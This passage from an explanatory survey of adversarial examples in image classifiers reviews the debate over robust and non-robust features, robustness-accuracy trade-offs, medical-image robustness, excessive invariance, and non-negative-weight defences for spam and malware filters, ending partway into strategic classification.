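An ordinary attack on an ordinary network therefore changes patterns that predict the label on unaltered images, though other adversarial examples may work differently. The 43.7% does not measure how much the first classifier relied on such patterns, because the second was trained in conditions where only those patterns could lead it to the right answer.

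### Building a robustified dataset

The other construction by Ilyas and colleagues goes in the opposite direction and tries to leave only robust features in the training images:

1. Adversarially train a classifier.
2. For each training photograph x, record g(x), the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer. These are the features from which it computes its answer.
3. Start from a different training photograph, chosen at random, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent to solve

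$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

4. Give the result, x_r, the label of x.
5. Train a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test photographs, with and without attacks.

The adjustment should make the adversarially trained classifier's features as useful in the new dataset as they were in the old one. All other features keep their values from the random starting photograph, so those values are unrelated to the label. This holds only if changing the pixels to match g(x) doesn't change those other features, which nobody can check directly.

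The attacks here are limited by Euclidean length.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control dataset came from the same steps, but with g taken from an ordinary classifier. The gap between the last two rows shows that changing only the training data can give a network some robustness, even though its training doesn't penalise fragile features. Vulnerability therefore can't be entirely the fault of the network's design or of ordinary training.

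The robustified classifier is far less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because it is trained on robustified images but tested on original photographs. In one version of the experiment, robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on robustified images the classifier had not seen, and 48.27% on the original test photographs. Making the robustified images also requires an adversarially trained network, so the method works better as an experiment than as a less computationally demanding substitute for adversarial training. Other researchers have since applied it to medical images.

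### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on these experiments, with replies. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two initially sceptical commenters reimplemented the relabelling experiment and reproduced its result. The disagreement was about what the result means.

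Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build attacks that use no predictive feature. The method takes the network f under attack and trains ten more networks on the same task from different random starting parameters. It then looks for a perturbed image x′ that makes the following sum small:

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class t. The second keeps the ten other networks predicting the correct class y, which rules out perturbations that would fool networks in general. With each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, these examples fooled f 98.6% of the time but caused the same error in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples from an ordinary attack.

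Nakkiran then labelled each non-transferring example as the next class on the list and trained a new network on them. On real photographs, the network gave the correct class 2.5% of the time and the next class 75.9% of the time. It had learned to classify images by their visible contents, as a person would have.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that removing the bugs would leave the fragile features, and the vulnerability, in place. They add that the result strengthens the link between transfer and features, because networks also learned nothing from the examples built not to transfer. Both points seem right. Their further argument, that networks trained on the shifted dataset favour fragile features over robust ones, is shakier. In their own experiment, the new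 network gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2%. But when Nakkiran ran it with an ordinary attack and a per-pixel budget, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, they were 33.2% and 27.3%. Every version shows learning from fragile features, but which kind of feature networks favour depends on the attack and the training set-up.

Nakkiran also built a task in which bugs appear although the data have no obvious fragile feature. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule can separate the two kinds even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9. A deep network was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. A shift of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test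 image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Fitting the wrong labels seems to have made the network change its answer abruptly between nearly identical images.

Every dataset has "non-robust features" under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, because for any robust feature one can construct a fragile feature that agrees with it on every image in the distribution and differs only on images just outside the distribution. Saying that a particular dataset has non-robust features is therefore uninformative. The relabelling experiment avoids this problem because it detects only fragile patterns that networks of common designs learn.

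### Learning from another model's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. A network trained only on photographs that another model had misclassified, using that model's wrong labels, classified test photographs better than one would expect. In a related experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits by training on pictures of clothing labelled by a digit classifier. On this view, Ilyas and colleagues had found another case of distillation, in which one model's knowledge passes to another through the labels it assigns.

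Engstrom and colleagues reply that feature distillation is what they were claiming. Their results hold when the second network has a different architecture from the first, so it cannot be copying the first network's parameters. It can copy an association between a pattern and a class, but this helps it classify real photographs only if the association holds in them. For example, a moderately accurate model might call a horse a frog because of the green background. A network trained on that mistake would learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true.

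There is evidence against a more radical reading, in which any large set of a model's answers determines the whole model, whatever patterns the images contain. The reading does hold for linear classifiers, since d + 1 random labelled points are enough to recover one with d inputs. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that deep networks are far more flexible, and cite a failed attempt to reconstruct one from its answers to random noise. Nakkiran's examples are stronger evidence, because their labels also match the first model's answers, yet the network trained on them did not gain that model's ability to classify photographs.

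Wallace's experiments weaken the inference from success on mislabelled images to fragile features. A network can also learn the green background from mislabelled data, and that background is probably a robust feature, at least against faint perturbations. The evidence for fragile features is the combination of a small perturbation budget and shifted labels, because robust features then point to the wrong class.

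### Features that help only one way of learning

All of these networks learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns in some other way. They trained networks on robustified images and, separately, on control images whose features come from an ordinary classifier. For each set they used ordinary supervised learning and three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached when the network had trained on the original photographs.

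On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of three designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, not "real" features.

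The transfer result limits the claim that different networks share fragile features. The low ratio is harder to interpret. Each non-robust image looks like a randomly chosen photograph with a faint pattern from a different photograph added, and its label matches the faint pattern. A method that never uses labels has to capture what fills most of the image, which is the irrelevant photograph. If the network then drops the faint pattern, the linear classifier has nothing from which to predict the label. The experiment therefore shows that these methods mostly fail to pick up the patterns, but the patterns may still predict the label, which is all that "useful" means in the definition being criticised.

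Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, to retest models trained on the robustified data. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, one supervised classifier had 12.37% robust accuracy, compared with 14.35% under projected gradient descent. A contrastive network trained on robustified images had 0.23%. They infer that robust features alone do not make a model robust, and that some of the vulnerability lies in the model.

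### A measure for single examples

The relabelling experiment gives one accuracy for a whole dataset. It cannot classify any particular adversarial example, and a dataset that mixed bugs with fragile features could still pass. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, propose a measure that works one example at a time. They train four more copies of the attacked network, with the same design, data and procedure but different random starting parameters, and average the probabilities that the copies assign to each class. Call this average f̃. If x is the original image with label y, and x′ is the attacked image that the original network assigns to class t, the measure is

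$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{c_{y,t}}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator c is the average distance between f̃'s outputs for two unaltered images, one from class y and one from class t. Dividing by c adjusts for how confident the copies are in general.

As an illustration with two classes, suppose the copies typically give a dog 95% for "dog" and a cat 5%. The distance between a typical dog and a typical cat is then 0.845. Now someone attacks a dog picture, and the original network calls it a cat:

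- If the copies drop from 95% to 94% for "dog", the distance is 0.019 and the measure is about 0.02. The copies hardly notice the perturbation, so it is probably a bug of the original network.
- If they drop to 90%, the measure is about 0.10.
- If they drop to 50%, it is about 0.54, an intermediate case.
- If they drop to 5%, the measure is 1. To the copies, the attacked dog differs from the original as much as a cat does, so the perturbation has changed something they all use.

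The measure relies on the assumption that retrained copies learn the same predictive features. Crawford and colleagues support this with earlier findings that networks trained from different random starts learn similar boundaries between classes, particularly networks of the design they use. They accept that the assumption may fail for other designs and datasets, especially where accuracy varies a lot between training runs. They also accept that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

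A second difficulty matters more for sorting legitimate features from the rest. The copies share the attacked network's design, training data and training procedure, so any fault that these produce every time will appear in all the copies, and the measure will count it as a feature of the data. Buckner's artefacts, if classifiers have them, would be faults of this kind. A low value is good evidence of a fault peculiar to one set of parameters, but a high value shows only that the copies share whatever the attack changed.

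Two checks support the measure. Crawford and colleagues first repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. The central result of 2019 therefore holds up, though with a lower figure for the more demanding version. When they used Nakkiran's method to generate non-transferring examples, the accuracies fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, which is close to chance. They then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the attacked images, as they had done with images during training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for non-transferring ones, 85.7% of which returned to the correct label.

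### How common bugs are

Crawford and colleagues applied the measure to successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Each budget limits how much an attack can change any pixel value. The last three rows give the share of successful examples below each cut-off.

| | Budget 1/255 | Budget 3/255 | Budget 5/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
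| Successful attacks below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Successful attacks below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

With the smallest perturbation budget, most successful attacks count as bugs under the loosest cut-off, but at 8/255 almost none do. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than changing a fragile feature, and that gradient-based attacks tend to use features instead when the budget is large enough.

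The shares cover only successful attacks, so they don't show a temporary rise in the number of bugs. The network's clean accuracy is 94.1%, and the attack lowers accuracy by about 28 points at 1/255 and about 90 at 3/255. Multiplying these drops by the shares below 0.10 gives bugs for roughly 18% of all test images at the smaller budget and 36% at the larger. The share counted as bugs also depends on the cut-off. On a dataset of house numbers, 34.7% of successful attacks at 3/255 fell below 0.10 but only 0.4% fell below 0.01.

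Adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack when the budget is small. But at 8/255, a budget researchers commonly test, 36.6% of the attacks that still succeed fall below 0.10, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary network. The share drops to 3.5% only at 32/255. A defender who removed every fragile feature from an adversarially trained network might therefore still face many successful attacks at 8/255.

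Bugs respond to a different remedy. When Crawford and colleagues nudged attacked images in random directions, the loss for the wrong label stayed low around examples that use features but rose steeply around bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that penalises steepness of a related kind. It resembles adversarial training but perturbs the network's parameters θ instead of the image:

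$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\nu\|<r} L(\theta+\nu, x, y)\Big]$$

Here ν is the change to the parameters and r is its largest allowed size. SAM raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of successful attacks below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. At 5/255 and above, it gave no more robustness than ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that SAM works by steering networks towards robust features. To test this, Crawford and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that both changed the copies' features and fooled the network. This perturbation averaged 0.013 per pixel value, or about 3/255, with and without SAM. For an adversarially trained network, it averaged 0.051, or about 13/255. SAM seems to remove bugs but leave the fragile features as fragile as before. This is also the best evidence that bugs and fragile features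 are distinct weaknesses.

### Why robustified data protects so little

Crawford and colleagues also rebuilt the robustified dataset. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 61.6%. A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified images had 2.0%, the same as one trained on the control images. The 2.0% is not directly comparable with the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, because they limited attacks to a Euclidean length of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, more than three times that limit. At 3/255, the network trained on the robustified images had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, against 83.2% for the adversarially trained one.

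Crawford and colleagues concluded that fragile features had come back in the robustified network. They had expected a different explanation, that robustified data removes the fragile features but not the bugs. At 8/255, however, only 9.6% of successful attacks on the network fell below 0.10, so the great majority changed something that its retrained copies also used. As a further check, they used the robustified network to build a new dataset by the same matching procedure. The images looked like their random starting photographs with faint noise added, as images built from an ordinary network do, whereas images built from an adversarially trained network visibly resemble the class on their label.

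Crawford and colleagues argue that a dataset does not fix which features a network will learn from it, because that depends on how the network processes the images. A robustified picture of a dog contains whatever pixel changes produce the "dog" response in an adversarially trained network, and an ordinary network can learn to respond to fragile parts of those changes. They cite earlier evidence that robust features are partly built out of useful fragile ones, which would make it hard for a dataset to pass on the robust features alone. On this account, Li and colleagues were wrong to treat the gap as a sign that robust features are not enough, because the dataset did not pass those features on intact.

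The argument is convincing for large budgets. It explains less of the gap at 3/255, where 40.3% of successful attacks on the robustified network fell below 0.10, so bugs must play a larger part there. The copies were also trained on robustified images, so a high value could reflect a pattern that was introduced in constructing those images and is absent from the original photographs.

### Choosing a test

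A defender with one suspicious image can start with the easiest check: flipping, cropping and rotating it to see whether the label reverts. Retraining a few copies of the network takes more compute but gives a result that is a matter of degree rather than yes or no. The relabelling and robustifying experiments each require a new dataset, and are better suited to studying a whole class of attacks. All of these tests should use the perturbation budget in the defender's own threat model, because the mixture of bugs and features changes so much between 1/255 and 8/255.

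| Test | What a defender can conclude | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Train on attacked images with shifted labels | High accuracy on real images means the attack changes predictive patterns | It averages over many examples; with random labels instead of shifted ones, robust features leak in |
| Train on robustified images | Robust accuracy above the control's means the data contribute to the vulnerability | The dataset may still hold fragile features, and a weak attack or small budget flatters the result |
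| Compare retrained copies | A value near 0 points to a bug in one model | A value near 1 may reflect a fault that every copy shares; the count of bugs depends on the cut-off |
| Flip, crop or rotate the attacked image | A label that reverts suggests a bug | It needs a network trained with the same alterations, and an attacker who expects the check can try to survive it |
| Train by methods that use no labels | Success shows that a feature is useful beyond one way of learning | Failure may mean only that the method ignores faint patterns |

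## Excluding the features an attacker can change

Robustness is the criterion of legitimacy that requires the least of a defender. The defender has to specify which changes an attacker can make, but does not need to know what a feature measures or why it is predictive.

A defender can apply the criterion through adversarial training, which relies on the training procedure to find and drop the fragile features. In fields such as spam filtering, where the attacker has fewer options, a designer can also list those options and manually exclude the features they affect.

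### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) devised a task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that is simple enough to calculate how much accuracy a classifier loses by excluding the features an attacker can change. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature is also +1 or −1, and matches the label with probability p, say 95%. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean η·y and variance 1. The example here uses d = 900 and η = 0.1.

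A single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 keeps the mean at 0.1 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√900, or about 0.033. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely more on this average than on the strong feature.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.8 at worst and keeps its sign. The mean of each weak feature moves from 0.1 to −0.1. The average of the weak features, which is an ensemble in Goh's sense, is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero and is right only 0.13% of the time. A linear classifier trained adversarially gives the weak features no weight and is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

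A cleverer classifier might hope to use the weak features on clean inputs and the strong one under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this hope fails. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can shift each feature by 2η or more, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

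The proof uses the fact that the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite one. When an attacked input's strong feature is correct, that feature points to the true label and the weak ones point against it. A clean input of the other class looks the same when its strong feature is wrong. The classifier cannot distinguish these two cases, so raising its accuracy on one lowers its accuracy on the other.

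Such conflicts make up 5% of clean inputs, so a classifier that errs on only 1% of clean inputs can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, conflicts make up 95% of inputs, and the classifier is right only when it follows the strong feature, so it gets at most a fifth of these right, or 19% of all attacked inputs. In the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, all the features point to the wrong label, and a classifier could get those right only by making far more errors on clean inputs.

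More training data would not remove the trade-off, because the proof applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. The proof does require the strong feature to be imperfect. If p were 1, that feature alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy. People recognise everyday objects well and small perturbations rarely fool them, which suggests that photographs contain robust features that are almost perfectly predictive. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. The theorem therefore shows that a dataset can force the trade-off, but not whether photographs of dogs and cats do.

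Networks trained on real photographs lose clean accuracy in practice. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues found that the drop grew with the training budget, which limits the change to each pixel value. The attack in the last column uses the same budget as the training.

| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
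| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Adding unaltered photographs to the training at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. With very little training data, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, but the advantage disappeared as the dataset grew.

Tsipras and colleagues also tried excluding features directly. To tell handwritten 5s from 7s, they kept only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label and trained a linear classifier on them with standard training. With few enough pixels, this classifier was more robust than an adversarially trained one. The method works when the features are pixels that a designer can rank and delete. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a deep network, and training on the robustified dataset gives much less protection than adversarial training.

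### What medical networks lose and gain

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on five sets of medical images, including CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound and microscope images of tissue. They used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that a common class can't dominate the score.

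Mouton and colleagues first repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, training new networks only on attacked images with random target labels. On real images, the network for the tissue dataset PathMNIST reached 59.24% accuracy (11% by guessing), and the network for the chest X-ray dataset PneumoniaMNIST reached 81.62% (50% by guessing). They attribute these scores to non-robust features alone, but some robust features leak into the training data when targets are random, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

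They then used adversarial training to discourage the networks from using non-robust features. They also tested the networks on images altered by noise, blur, contrast changes, compression and similar corruptions, to see how well they performed under changes that no attacker had chosen.

| Balanced accuracy | PathMNIST (tissue) | OctMNIST (retinal scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, clean images | 88.55% | 82.90% |
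| Adversarially trained network, clean images | 76.08% | 72.60% |
| Ordinary network, corrupted images | 24.89% | 27.72% |
| Adversarially trained network, corrupted images | 45.78% | 60.90% |
| Adversarially trained network, under attack | 57.45% | 59.00% |

Across the five sets, excluding non-robust features lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. Under attack, the ordinary networks' accuracy fell to almost zero, while the adversarially trained networks' accuracy stayed between 57% and 74%. On four of the sets, the adversarially trained network also did best on corrupted images.

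PneumoniaMNIST was the exception, as the adversarially trained network did not come first on corrupted images and even the network trained only on attacked images did well. A feature that an attacker can reverse may therefore survive ordinary noise, because noise, unlike an attack, is not aimed in the most damaging direction.

Mouton and colleagues list several limits. They tested artificial corruptions but not images from other sources. Training the ordinary networks on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap, but they did not do this. All the networks shared one convolutional design and took images of only 32 by 32 pixels as input, and all the tasks were classification.

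The lack of images from other sources matters most for deciding which features are legitimate. A perturbation of 4/255 cannot erase a hospital's metal token from an X-ray, so adversarial training would not discourage a network from using it. Good results on blurred images are weak evidence that a network will work at a new hospital.

### How far robust accuracy has risen

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that Li and colleagues used. Its best-known table covers CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In late 2020, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% there, and the leading entry scored 65.87%.

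By 2024, after a decade of work on adversarial examples, the record had reached 71%, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised it to 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The best clean accuracy on the same tiny photographs was close to 100%. Other defences may have passed 74% since.

To see whether larger models and more data would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from model size, dataset size and image quality. Their best network used 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful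 processors then available. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained and assumes that nobody finds a more efficient design or training method.

They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that people would agree with the original labels on only about 90% of attacked images. In the rest, the attack had changed the picture so much that the label no longer fitted. One photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people who labelled it, but the leaderboard counts a network as wrong unless it still answers "horse".

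When photographs are this small, a budget of 8/255 is therefore enough to change what some of them show. A network would have to disagree with people about those photographs to get a perfect score on the leaderboard.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A network shows excessive invariance when it keeps its answer even though the correct label has changed, which is the opposite of the error in the panda attack. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found this error in ordinary networks. For almost any image in two standard collections, they could alter the content that determines its class without changing the network's internal activations. They traced part of the problem to the usual loss function. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported that training a network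 to resist small perturbations makes the problem worse.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on handwritten digits, then the only image task on which networks were robust to large perturbations. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but a network with too much invariance still labels it a 3.

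To make such images automatically, they took a digit and searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then altered the original towards that image as far as the budget permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When the budget let each pixel change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic method succeeded 37% of the time and the hand-made changes 88%.

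One network tested on these images came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change within the same budget of 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the budget it covers includes changes that turn one digit into another.

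An undefended network did better on these images than any of the robust networks tested. On the successful attacks with a budget of 0.3, it agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with that budget never agreed with them. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

A network can be this insensitive to changes in its input and still score well because datasets contain features that are too robust. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels in a digit. In general, this number should barely help predict whether a digit is an 8, since anyone can write an 8 with a thin pen. But in the standard dataset, where the digits are centred and similar in style, it predicts 8s fairly well, and a perturbation of 0.4 does not remove the correlation.

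A simplified version of their theoretical model shows why adversarial training would favour such a feature. Suppose one feature is +0.5 or −0.5 and defines the correct label. A second is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of the data, but only because of the collection method. If the attacker can shift each feature by 0.6, they can reverse the sign of the first but not the second. Adversarial training then relies on the second, and the measured robust accuracy is 95%. But an attacker who reverses the first feature has changed the correct label, so the classifier should change its answer.

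A smaller budget reduces this error but brings back the original one. For a given digit, a change of size 0.3 may turn it into another digit, while a different change of size 0.4 leaves it perfectly legible. No single budget handles both changes correctly, because a budget below 0.3 does not cover the legible change, and a budget of 0.4 requires the network to ignore the change of digit.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest known example.

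Rotating and shifting the training digits as well as perturbing them was a partial remedy. This makes it harder for a network to rely on accidental regularities in the dataset. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

Robustness is a poor definition of legitimacy because it excludes fragile features that carry real information about a disease. It also includes features like the number of bright pixels, which are robust to the attack but have little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

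### Listing the attacker's moves

Photographs are difficult partly because distance in pixels only crudely describes what an attacker can do. We can describe the attacker's options more accurately for spam and malware filters. A malware author needs the program to keep working, so altering or deleting existing code is risky, but adding unused content to the end of the file is easy. Spammers can likewise add ordinary words to a message, which is known as the "good word" attack.

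Suppose a spam filter adds up points for the words in a message and blocks anything that scores 4 or more. "Prize" scores 3, "transfer" scores 2, and "meeting" and "agenda" score −2 each. A message offering a prize by bank transfer scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score falls to 3 and the message gets through.

If the designer now sets the two negative scores to zero, the message still scores at least 5 whatever the spammer adds, and the spammer can get past the filter only by dropping "prize" or "transfer". The designer has excluded the features that count in a message's favour because a spammer can fake them by adding words.

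The general condition is that the score never falls when any feature rises. If w is the list of weights, none of them negative, and x′ is at least as large as x in every feature, then

$$w^\top x' \;\ge\; w^\top x$$

Classifiers of this kind are called monotone. They can be multilayer networks as well as simple sums, because a network is monotone if every layer is. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) enforced monotonicity by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Signs of a harmless file still help to set the threshold, but they cannot offset signs of malware in a particular file.

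Fleshman and colleagues tested the idea against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but can only add content. They used MalConv (a network that reads a program's raw bytes), a simpler malware detector that looks for particular six-byte sequences, and spam filters trained on two email collections.

| Classifier | Evasion by padding, ordinary | Evasion by padding, non-negative | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, non-negative |
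|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Six-byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam, 2006 emails | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 emails | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

Adding just seven words got every spam message past the ordinary 2006 filter, and adding four got every message past the ordinary 2007 filter.

Accuracy falls because the classifier can no longer use evidence that an input is harmless. A legitimate email about a prize, a bank transfer and a meeting scores 3 with the original spam filter but 5 with the monotone one. The designer must either block it or raise the threshold and miss more spam. The malware detectors lost accuracy mostly by missing more malicious files. The share that MalConv caught fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while the share of its alarms that were correct hardly changed.

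Whether the non-negative version is worth using depends on how many attackers use padding. The ordinary MalConv catches 97.2% of malware without padding and about 4.6% with it, while the non-negative version catches about 88% either way. On these figures, the non-negative version catches more malware overall once roughly one malicious file in eleven has padding. Fleshman and colleagues suggest running both and switching to the non-negative version when there are signs of an attack. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) tried looser restrictions on the weights to recover some of the lost accuracy.

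The 0.6% that still evaded the non-negative MalConv reveals a weakness in the argument. MalConv fills the unused space after each file with a padding symbol so that all inputs have the same length. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network learned to treat the symbol as a weak sign of malware. Attackers who appended content, even random bytes, replaced some of these symbols and so lowered the score.

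Adding content to a file does not always raise every feature. A spam filter that used the proportion of suspicious words instead of their number would have the same problem, because each added harmless word lowers the proportion. A designer has to check how each feature responds to the attacker's changes, as well as the signs of the weights.

Later work found a larger weakness in MalConv itself. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites several studies that defeated the non-negative MalConv by appending content. It traces the failure to the layer that converts each byte into a list of numbers. A higher byte value does not necessarily produce higher numbers, so the network is not monotone even if all its weights are non-negative. *Mal2GCN* applies the restriction to a different detector without that layer, so injecting code cannot hide malware that the detector would otherwise catch.

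Even a truly monotone classifier protects only against additions. A malware author can still rewrite the program or "pack" it, which means compressing or encrypting the code to hide its contents until it runs. Fleshman and colleagues accept this, but argue that forcing attackers into more demanding methods is valuable in itself. They cite a survey in which nine out of ten studies of evading detectors for malicious PDFs considered only additions.

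The approach does not carry over well to photographs. An attacker can make any pixel lighter or darker, so features can fall as well as rise, and image classification has no equivalent of the "harmless" class that an attacker always wants to reach. Fleshman and colleagues adapted non-negative weights to image classifiers and found some resistance to weaker attacks, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks defeat it.

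### Gaming and improvement

A spam message is still spam after the spammer adds harmless words. In other settings, changing a feature can also change the correct label. A job applicant who gains experience because an employer values it may become a better candidate. Strategic classification is the study of how people change their own features to get a favourable decision.

The usual model gives each change a cost instead of setting a fixed budget. A person with features x, facing a classifier f, chooses the change a that maximises

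$$f(x+a) - c(a;x)$$

where c is the cost of making the change. Much of the early research treated every such response as manipulation and looked for classifiers that resist it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate two cases. A response is gaming if it changes the classifier's prediction but not the true label, and improvement if it changes the label for the better as well. They measure the improvement a classifier brings about as the average label after people respond minus the average label before.

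The running example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If skilled engineers simply contribute more, an applicant who contributes more to impress the company does not become more skilled, and the response is gaming. If contributing teaches people to program better, the same response is improvement. Past data could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases, so the company cannot tell from the correlation alone which response it will encourage.

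Miller and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose someone had a general method that, for any set of features, label and costs, either produced a classifier that leads to improvement or correctly reported that none exists. Suppose also that they know which pairs of variables are directly linked, but not which variable in each pair is the cause. They could then use the method to find the direction of every link:

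1. Pick two linked variables, A and B, and treat B as the label.
2. Set the costs so that people can change A freely but would lose by changing anything else.
3. Ask the method for a classifier that leads people to improve B.
4. If it finds one, A causes B, because changing A raised B. If it reports that none exists, B causes A.

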